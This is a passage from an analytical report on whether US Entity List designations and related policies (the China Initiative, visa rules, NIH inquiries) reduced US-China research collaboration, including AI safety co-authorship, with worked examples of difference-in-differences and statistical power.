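Only one pair of results seems to really conflict. Kitajima and Okamura find that the two countries grew closer until 2018, while Gallo and colleagues find that they moved apart from the start of the century. One study covers the natural sciences and the other only AI, but the results probably differ mainly because the studies compare joint papers with different baselines.

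Kitajima and Okamura compare joint US-China papers with all papers by either country, including those written only by Chinese scientists. Gallo and colleagues compare them with the number a random model predicts from each country's international collaborations. If Chinese scientists who used to write only with each other begin to write with partners around the world, their joint papers with Americans grow as a share of everything the two countries write, so Kitajima and Okamura's measure of distance shrinks. But China then has far more foreign partnerships in total, so the expected number of papers with Americans in Gallo and colleagues' model also rises. If collaboration with Pakistan or Singapore grows faster than collaboration with the United States, the actual number of US-China papers still rises but falls behind the expected number.

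WIRED's steady count is also compatible with a long decline in joint papers. NeurIPS accepts only a small share of the world's AI papers, and its authors may be unusually well connected abroad. The count begins five years after the peak, so joint papers could have fallen before it started and then settled at a lower level.

In all of these studies, joint work has not kept up with the two countries' output since about 2019. They give much less support to the claim that American and Chinese AI researchers have largely stopped working together.

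### Joint papers on AI safety

The main series on safety research ends too early to cover the recent listings. Bucknall and colleagues used ETO's data to chart the countries of foreign co-authors on American researchers' safety papers each year. China overtook Britain as the largest partner in 2017 and kept that position. Most American safety papers had no foreign co-author. The chart uses full counting, so a paper with Chinese and British co-authors counts for both countries.

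Bucknall and colleagues left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so their series ends in 2022, more than two years before Zhipu AI and BAAI joined the Entity List. It does cover three years after the listing of SenseTime and Megvii in October 2019, and China was still the largest partner then. Joint papers with China therefore did not fall far enough for Britain to move ahead, but a smaller fall could have left the ranking unchanged.

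ETO has published newer figures on safety research, though they cover national output, not joint papers. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023, some 2% of all AI research. American institutions appeared on 30% of them and Chinese ones on 12%. American-Chinese papers therefore cannot have been more than 12% of the total, or about 5,400 in six years, and the real number is certainly much lower. The figures include only articles with English titles and abstracts, so they miss safety research that appeared only in Chinese.

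ETO's later *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* improves the records of authors' institutions and extends the data to 2024, which is still before the 2025 listings. ETO last updated *CAT*, its tracker of research by country, in December 2025. Even a complete figure for 2025 would mostly count work that began before March of that year.

#### What counts as a safety paper

Journals and databases have no agreed category for AI safety, so ETO wrote its own definition. It covers research on making AI systems do what they are meant to do in real-world use, with as little unintended harm as possible. This includes work on whether models work reliably on unusual inputs, on explaining their decisions, on bias, and on keeping them in line with human intentions. The definition leaves out surveys of researchers and most work on privacy and public policy. ETO says it made the definition broad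 on purpose and that readers should treat the numbers as estimates.

A broad definition of safety research can hide opposite trends. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 joint papers include 60 on unusual inputs, 25 on bias and 15 on dangerous behaviour by advanced models. A few years later the counts are 40, 25 and 30. Joint safety work has fallen from 100 papers to 95 under the broad definition, but has doubled under a narrow definition that includes only the last group.

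Another problem is how ETO found the papers. Its staff labelled a sample of articles by hand, and the team then used keywords and similar rules to train a program that sorted the rest. Because safety papers are rare, even an accurate program wrongly includes many others. If it found every real safety paper but also picked out 1% of the other AI papers, about a third of its "safety" papers would be about something else. Chinese institutions are more prominent in AI research generally than in safety research, so these errors would probably overstate China's share of safety research and might also inflate the number of joint papers.

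Other reasonable definitions of AI safety research include different papers. ETO's *Who cares about trust?* compares its safety articles with a collection on "trustworthy AI" assembled by two researchers. Each set had about 30,000 articles over five years, but they only partly overlapped. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* describes two largely separate communities, one concerned with deceptive models and existential risk and the other with present harms such as social bias. A co-authorship count that includes both mainly reflects collaboration in the larger one.

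In *Whose fairness?*, a study of the second community, Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) collected 692 papers on AI bias, most of them published since 2022, and counted the joint papers between countries. The United States had 29 with Britain, 17 with Canada, 14 with Germany and 13 with China. The choice of papers greatly affects the ranking, since China comes fourth here but was America's largest partner in ETO's much broader collection.

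Chinese researchers also wrote fewer of these papers, so a fair comparison has to account for that. The collection includes 389 papers with American authors, 79 with British, 60 with German and 60 with Chinese authors. Dividing the number of papers each country's researchers wrote jointly with Americans by the square root of the product of the two countries' totals gives about 0.17 for Britain, 0.09 for Germany and 0.09 for China. By this measure, American bias researchers work with China about as much as with Germany, an ally, and about half as much as with Britain.

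Thirteen papers are too few to support much more than that. Three more American-Chinese papers would have brought the count to 16 and put China ahead of Germany. Shrestha and colleagues searched several large databases and one conference on fairness, then followed citations and checked by hand which papers were relevant. A search that started from Chinese journals might have found more Chinese work. The study also gives only one total for the whole period, so it can't show whether joint work on bias rose or fell after any of the listings.

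Even within bias research, Chinese institutions contributed 19.1% of the work on bias in language models but only 1.5% of the work on general methods for making AI fair. Joint papers could therefore fall simply because researchers in both countries moved to subjects where they had fewer colleagues in the other country.

### Cooperation that leaves no joint paper

Much safety work never becomes a scholarly article. Semafor, reporting on an earlier Georgetown study, noted that OpenAI did not appear as a major contributor to the research, although the company's head, Sam Altman, had said that more and more of its staff thought about safety all the time. If an engineer at an American company privately told a Chinese developer about a flaw in its model, and the developer fixed it, both countries would be safer. No database would record that exchange, or its loss if the engineer stopped sharing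 such warnings after the developer was blacklisted.

Co-authorship counts also easily miss joint evaluations, because the institutes in the international testing network publish reports under their organisations' names, and many databases do not index government reports as articles. A test of whether a model can help build a weapon adds at most one to the count, even though it may be worth more for safety than dozens of papers on image recognition.

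Researchers can also use each other's work without working together. WIRED found that 63 NeurIPS papers with American authors used Qwen, Alibaba's language model, and that 106 papers with authors at Chinese institutions used Meta's Llama models. Similarly, if a laboratory in Shanghai posts a set of safety questions and a team in Boston tests a model with them, the two share a benchmark but have no joint paper. Citations record some of this use, and Gallo and colleagues also found fewer citations between American and Chinese AI papers than their model predicts.

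A listing probably does little to stop this kind of exchange, because export law does not cover published work. But a team that only downloads the questions cannot ask how the authors chose them.

Co-authorship counts can also overstate cooperation. A co-author may have contributed one dataset and never spoken to the rest of the team, and a paper may count as international only because one scientist has posts in two countries. For BAAI, though, undercounting is the greater risk, because its main contribution to safety was probably its dialogues and forums, which produce statements rather than papers.

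## Whether listing caused the decline

Joint research by American and Chinese scientists stopped keeping pace with the two countries' output in about 2019. The Commerce Department put Huawei, SenseTime and Megvii on the Entity List that year, but the timing alone does not show that the listings caused the decline. Between 2018 and 2020 the US government also investigated scientists with Chinese ties and tightened its visa rules, and the pandemic stopped most travel. Any of these could have reduced joint work without the listings.

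To measure the effect of a listing, we would need to know how many joint papers the listed organisation would have written without it. Nobody can observe this, so researchers estimate it from similar organisations that the government did not list. The estimate depends heavily on how similar those organisations are to the listed one.

### Other causes in the same years

The China Initiative, the Justice Department's programme against Chinese economic espionage, ran from November 2018 to early 2022. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) reports that only a small share of the cases included charges of economic espionage. In many others, prosecutors accused researchers of hiding Chinese posts or income while they received federal grants. A scientist could face such accusations over a partner that was not on any list.

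Aghion and colleagues cite a 2021 survey of 1,949 researchers at leading American universities. Of those who had done research involving China in the previous three years, 16% had ended or suspended a collaboration early or unexpectedly. About 61% of this group said they wanted to distance themselves from colleagues in China because of the China Initiative, which was the most common reason. The survey is rare direct evidence of motive, and it points to a cause other than listing. However, some respondents may have named the best-known policy when they meant the general political climate.

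The National Institutes of Health (NIH) began its own inquiries into foreign ties in August 2018. By July 2021 they had involved at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and 90% of the cases concerned China, according to *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*.

Visa rules also became stricter. Wagner and Cai note that the United States added scrutiny for Chinese students and visiting scholars in 2018, and that American universities reported a drop in Chinese students as early as 2019. In May 2020 a presidential proclamation barred many graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy. The proclamation and the Entity List affected some of the same institutions within months of each other, which complicates any study of listed universities. Visa limits can also reduce the number of joint papers years later, since former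 students often keep writing with their American supervisors.

The pandemic stopped most visits in 2020, and China kept its borders largely closed until January 2023. These disruptions would explain a general decline in collaboration better than a decline with only one country, because Chinese scientists could not easily visit Paris or London either.

Some causes of the decline lie in China. In 2020 the government told universities to rely less on counts of papers in international indexes when evaluating staff, which reduced one reward for publishing with foreigners. The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, can require a security review before an organisation sends important data abroad, so a Chinese laboratory may have to refuse to share a dataset with an American partner. It is unclear how much either change reduced joint work.

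Finally, Chinese science has improved. A researcher in Beijing who needed an American partner for a particular skill in 2010 may now find a partner with that skill in Beijing. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about students, who may stay in China because its universities have improved. A simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute such choices to political tension.

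### How difference-in-differences works

Economists often handle this problem with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group over the same period. The table gives invented numbers of papers that researchers at two Chinese universities wrote with American co-authors.

| | Before the listing | After the listing | Change |
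|---|---|---|---|
| Listed university | 200 | 150 | −50 |
| Unlisted university | 160 | 140 | −20 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −30 |

The unlisted university lost 20 papers for reasons other than listing, such as the pandemic. If the listed university would also have lost 20 for such reasons, it would have written 180 papers without the listing. It wrote 150, so the estimated effect of the listing is a loss of 30 papers. Comparing only the listed university's output before and after would have given an estimate of 50.

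The key assumption, called parallel trends, is that without the listing both universities' output would have changed by the same amount, measured either in papers or as a percentage. The unlisted university's papers fell by 12.5%. The same percentage fall would have left the listed university with 175 papers, which makes the estimated effect 25 papers instead of 30.

Researchers usually test the assumption by checking whether the two groups followed similar trends in the years before the event. Similar trends support the assumption, but they don't rule out a second event that affected the listed group more at the same time. If the visa proclamation reduced the listed university's output by 15 more papers than the unlisted one's, the listing explains only 15 of the 30.

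The comparison also fails if the listing affects the unlisted university. Suppose that each university would have lost 30 papers without the listing. Because of the listing, the listed university loses another 20, and American authors write 10 of those with the unlisted university instead. These figures produce the table above, so the method again gives an effect of 30. But the listing reduced the listed university's joint papers by only 20, and the two countries' total by only 10. If the listing had instead made American scientists wary of all Chinese partners, the method would underestimate the loss, because the unlisted university would have lost papers too.

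### The seven listed universities

The closest study of listing and joint papers is *The impact of Economic Sanctions towards China-US Scientific Collaboration* by Lu and Xiao (2025), two researchers at Hohai University in Nanjing. They collected records of 361,573 publications from the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of Chinese universities with historical ties to the defence industry. The group includes Beihang University, Northwestern Polytechnical University, Harbin Institute of Technology and Harbin Engineering University.

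Joint papers with American institutions grew from 2007 to 2019 and then declined, while those with other Chinese institutions and with countries such as France and Russia kept growing until 2023. This is evidence against the pandemic as the main cause, because the pandemic would probably have hurt work with France as well. But the China Initiative and the visa rules could also explain the decline, since they too affected American partners in particular.

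Lu and Xiao did not compare the seven listed universities with unlisted Chinese ones. Joint papers with Americans fell as a share of all Chinese research after 2019, so the decline at the seven may have been no steeper than at other universities. Lu and Xiao say in their abstract that the sanctions harmed researchers in both countries, but they concede in their conclusion that they have "not yet quantified the causal effects".

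The listing dates weaken the argument further. Lu and Xiao write that the two Harbin universities joined the Entity List in May 2019 and that all seven were on it by the end of 2020. But Beihang had been on it for 18 years when the decline began. The University of Georgia's *Export Control*, which reproduces entries from the list, traces Beihang's to a rule of 14 May 2001 (Federal Register, *Entity List*, 2001). Iowa State University's *Universities on Lists of Parties of Concern* (2022) gives the same date. Northwestern Polytechnical was on the list by September 2016, when a rule tightened its existing entry (Federal Register, 2016).

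The Harbin universities appear to have been listed only in June 2020, a year later than Lu and Xiao say, and the remaining three in December 2020. If so, the decline began before five of the seven universities were listed and long after the other two were. Papers published in early 2020 also report work done in 2019 or earlier, so the 2020 listings can hardly have started the decline, although they may have deepened it.

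Beihang's history also shows that joint papers can grow while a university is on the list. Perhaps few American scientists noticed the list before the trade dispute, and old listings began to deter them only after 2018. A useful test would compare Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical, which were already on the list, with the five universities added later. If joint papers fell equally steeply at all seven, new listings could not be the main reason.

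Some of the numbers in the paper disagree with one another:

- The methods section counts 249,151 papers led by the seven universities and 4,827 led by American institutions. The results section gives 203,112 and 4,407 for what seem to be the same two groups.
- Lu and Xiao say they removed 42 of the American-led papers because of missing information, but the total is 4,827 both before and after the removal.
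- They say they excluded papers "published before 2024", which would remove nearly everything they analyse. They presumably meant the opposite.

The most doubtful figure is 203,112, which the text describes as the number of papers that the seven universities led with American partners. That would be about 58% of the 350,686 co-authored papers in the collection, whereas Wagner and Cai found American co-authors on about a tenth of papers from China as a whole. The figure therefore probably includes many papers with no American author. The trend in the charts may still be right, but readers cannot tell exactly which papers the charts count.

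### Effects on listed companies

*Technological Decoupling?* (2024), a World Bank working paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, has the best causal evidence on the Entity List itself. They used patents, which name the inventors and so show who worked together. They matched Chinese companies listed between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted companies in the same industry that had similar patent histories, and compared the two groups using difference-in-differences.

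After listing, companies applied for 9.9% fewer patents than the comparison group, or 14.0% fewer when the researchers weighted patents by citations. The average number of American inventors per patent fell by 0.115, a large change compared with the sample average of 0.11, though the margin of error is wide, from about 0.04 to 0.19. The number of European inventors fell by less. Cao and colleagues write that work with inventors from richer Asian economies seems to have increased, but their estimate for all listed companies is too imprecise to support this.

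Among listed companies, patents fell only at those that had previously worked with American inventors. The number of American inventors per patent also fell at these companies, but it rose at the others. That rise may mean little, because a company that starts with no American inventors cannot have fewer.

The listed and comparison companies followed similar trends before the listings, which supports the method. The size of the effect is less certain, because a second statistical method, designed for companies listed in different years, estimates a fall in patents of about 24% instead of 10%. Cao and colleagues treat the two results as consistent, and both do show a decline.

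Patents fell by nearly 7% at unlisted Chinese companies in the same technical fields as important listed ones. The number of American inventors per patent did not change significantly across these companies as a whole, but it fell among those that already had American partners. A listing may therefore also disrupt partnerships with companies it does not name.

Cao and colleagues removed research institutes from their data, so an organisation like BAAI would not have been in the study. Listing also probably reduces joint patents more than joint papers. A company usually keeps an invention secret until it applies for a patent, so sharing the work with an American can require a licence, while most open research needs no licence.

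### Companies that spend more after listing

Other studies of listed companies seem to contradict the World Bank result. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, which covers companies on China's stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022, reports that listing increased patent applications and research spending. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* reports that listing raised research spending relative to company size by 16.58% in the following year.

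Part of the disagreement comes from measuring research intensity as research spending divided by total assets. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found no significant change in listed companies' research spending, but the companies' total assets fell. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, estimate the fall in assets at 36%. If a company with assets of 100 spends 10 on research and its assets shrink to 64, its research intensity rises from 10% to nearly 16% without any extra spending.

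This does not explain the conflicting findings on patents, which come from studies of different companies and years. Later listings may also have had different effects from earlier ones, since Hayakawa and Yang found that the Chinese government gave more subsidies to companies under the strictest restrictions.

Which side is right about output hardly matters to the question of cooperation. A company that loses its American partners and hires 50 engineers in Shenzhen may file more patents than before and still cooperate less. Of these studies, only the one by Cao and colleagues measures who worked with whom.

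### Effects of the investigations on scientists

Aghion and colleagues compared two groups of Chinese researchers from 2013 to 2021. Between 2008 and 2012, the 23,662 researchers in the first group had relied heavily on American co-authors and had no European ones, while the 17,858 in the second had relied on European co-authors and had no American ones. The study covered 16 fields, including computer science.

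After 2018, the first group's papers with American co-authors fell by about 7% relative to the second group's papers with European co-authors. In leading journals, they fell by about 14%. Citations of all the first group's papers, including those without American co-authors, fell by 6%.

The loss came from new partnerships. The annual chance of publishing with a new American co-author fell by about 1.8 percentage points from 24.5%, while the chance of publishing with a long-standing one rose by 1.5 points. Researchers found replacement co-authors in other countries or at home, but these were cited less often on average. If a listing has the same effect, BAAI might keep its old American partners for years without gaining new ones, and the total number of joint papers would fall slowly.

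Aghion and colleagues study the China Initiative, a name they use for all the restrictions on research ties that the first Trump administration introduced in 2018. Their data run until 2021, so they also include any effects of the 2019 and 2020 listings. However, most Chinese researchers did not work for a listed organisation, so the listings probably explain only a small part of the result.

The study of the NIH investigations compared 35,140 life scientists in the United States who had Chinese co-authors between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 whose foreign co-authors were all from other countries. After 2018, the first group's publications in the main medical database fell by 2.1% relative to the second group's, and citations of those publications fell by 10.1%. The decline began in 2019, before the pandemic. Joint work with China fell, and work with other countries did not make up for it.

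Scientists at universities where the press had reported an investigation fared no worse than those elsewhere, so fear seems to spread well beyond the people the government names. If the same is true of listings, unlisted Chinese institutes also lose partners, and comparing listed institutes with unlisted ones will understate the damage.

Flynn and colleagues date the change to 2016, when Donald Trump's first presidential campaign made hostility to China central to American politics. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, compared with other students. Chinese scientists also cited American work less often, relative to British work, while American scientists cited Chinese work as much as before. The change therefore began two years before the China Initiative and three years before the United States added the first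 AI companies to the Entity List. A study that used 2016 to 2018 as its baseline would start from a level that politics had already lowered.

There is some evidence that the pressure affected computing in particular. Li and colleagues, who found that American scientists with Chinese co-authors lost federal funding, also checked who had stopped publishing. By the end of 2021, 92% of these scientists were still publishing, compared with 95% of the comparison group. Departures were concentrated in a few areas, including engineering and computing.

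| Study | Event | Groups compared | Effect on ties between the countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Entity List additions, 2013–2019 | Listed and unlisted Chinese companies | 0.115 fewer American inventors per patent |
| Aghion and colleagues | US restrictions of 2018 | Chinese researchers with American or European co-authors | 7% fewer papers with American co-authors |
| *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* | NIH investigations from 2018 | US life scientists with Chinese or other foreign co-authors | Fewer papers with China, without replacement |
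| Flynn and colleagues | Tensions from 2016 | Chinese and other students | 15% less likely to start a US doctorate |

Only the study by Cao and colleagues isolates the effect of listing, and it leaves out research institutes. The other studies show that political pressure reduces scientific ties even when no rule forbids them. This makes it more plausible that listing has an effect, but it also makes political pressure a well-supported explanation for the fall after 2019, even without the lists.

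### What carries over to AI safety

This evidence applies to BAAI only if a research institute reacts to listing as a company does. It may not, since most of BAAI's joint research needs no licence. But an American professor probably gains less from a paper with BAAI than an engineering company gains from a valuable patent, so a smaller worry may be enough to deter the professor.

One also has to assume that safety researchers behave like other scientists. They might be more persistent, because many believe that contact with Chinese laboratories could prevent a disaster. Or they might be more cautious, because many depend on a few donors and want to keep the trust of officials in Washington. None of the causal studies separates safety research from other work, so there is no evidence on which tendency is stronger.

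In the study by Aghion and colleagues, a Chinese researcher could replace a lost American partner with a German one and remain almost as productive. For safety cooperation between the United States and China, the German partner is a poor substitute because the American and Chinese laboratories still have no contact. A better substitute would be a link between the same American laboratory and an unlisted Chinese institute, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Studies that follow only listed institutions cannot detect such a link.

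### The problem of small numbers

Even a perfect comparison group would not help much if BAAI has few American co-authors. Suppose, for illustration, that it would normally write 10 papers a year with them.

The number of joint papers varies by chance from year to year. If papers appear independently of one another at an average rate of 10 a year, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly *k* papers in a year as e^(−10) × 10^k / k!. Adding up the results for 0 to 6 papers gives 0.13, so BAAI would write 6 or fewer about 13% of the time even if nothing had changed. A drop from 10 joint papers to 6 after the listing would be a 40% fall, but weak evidence that the listing had any effect.

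Researchers usually count a drop as statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. With a normal rate of 10 papers a year, that means a count of 4 or fewer. If the listing halved the rate to 5, the count would be that low only 44% of the time, so a one-year study would probably miss even an effect that large.

Counting papers over more years makes a fall easier to detect. Over three years, the normal total would be 30 joint papers, and researchers could treat 20 or fewer as evidence of a fall. They would then detect a halving 92% of the time, but if the listing reduced joint papers by only a quarter, they would still miss it about two times in three.

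Safety papers are rarer still. If, on average, one of the 10 papers a year is about safety, BAAI would write none in 37% of ordinary years. It would take three such years in a row to reach the 5% standard. The actual uncertainty is greater, because one team often writes several papers at once and researchers must estimate the normal rate from a few earlier years.

### A study that could answer the question

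A better study would combine data on many organisations listed at different times. For AI research, it could include SenseTime and Megvii, listed in October 2019, the universities listed in 2020, Zhipu AI and BAAI, listed in 2025, and the University of Science and Technology of China, whose listing George Mason University dates to May 2024. If cooperation fell after each organisation's own listing date, an event that affected everyone in 2020 could not easily explain the fall.

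A study would need to compare each listed organisation with several unlisted Chinese ones that had similar output, subjects and numbers of American co-authors before the listing. It might match BAAI with the Shanghai AI Laboratory and institutes at Peking University. Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical could serve as a check, because a new listing could not explain a sudden fall in their international collaboration in 2020.

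The researchers should also compare American with European co-authors at each organisation. Suppose that at the listed institutes, joint papers with Americans fall by 30% and those with Europeans by 10%, while at the unlisted ones they fall by 15% and 10%. The gap is 20 percentage points at the listed institutes and 5 at the unlisted ones, so listing could explain the 15-point difference. This comparison removes the effect of causes that apply equally to all of an institute's foreign partners, such as Chinese data rules. It would slightly understate the effect of listing if European scientists also withdrew because of American export law.

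The study should count new pairs of co-authors separately from old ones, since Aghion and colleagues found that the two moved in opposite directions. At least two people who don't know which institutes are listed should read the papers and decide which are about safety, using both a narrow and a broad definition. Conference programmes could show whether foreign safety researchers still come to speak, and testing reports could show whether institutes still work together. The researchers should also count American scientists' papers with unlisted Chinese institutes, to find out whether collaboration with China fell or only moved to other institutes there.

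Where possible, the researchers should date each paper by when it was first submitted or posted, not when it was published. They need at least three years of data before and after a listing, which for BAAI would mean waiting until 2028.

Other restrictions will complicate the analysis before then. Universities stop being a clean comparison once the Pentagon adds them to its research list, as it did with Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong in July 2026. The National Science Foundation's planned ban would also forbid some work with BAAI that the Entity List allows. Researchers could still study the period from March 2025 until the ban, but the sample for BAAI alone would be very small.

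Databases do not record declined invitations or abandoned plans, so researchers would have to learn about them through interviews. They could promise confidentiality and ask American and Chinese scientists about every joint project they had considered in the previous three years, including those that never began. For each project that failed, they would ask whether the reason was an export rule, a funder, a visa, concern about reputation, a Chinese restriction or a lack of interest. Memory is unreliable, and people may give flattering reasons for a failure. Asking about all failed projects before mentioning the lists would make respondents less likely to blame a listing because the question suggested it.
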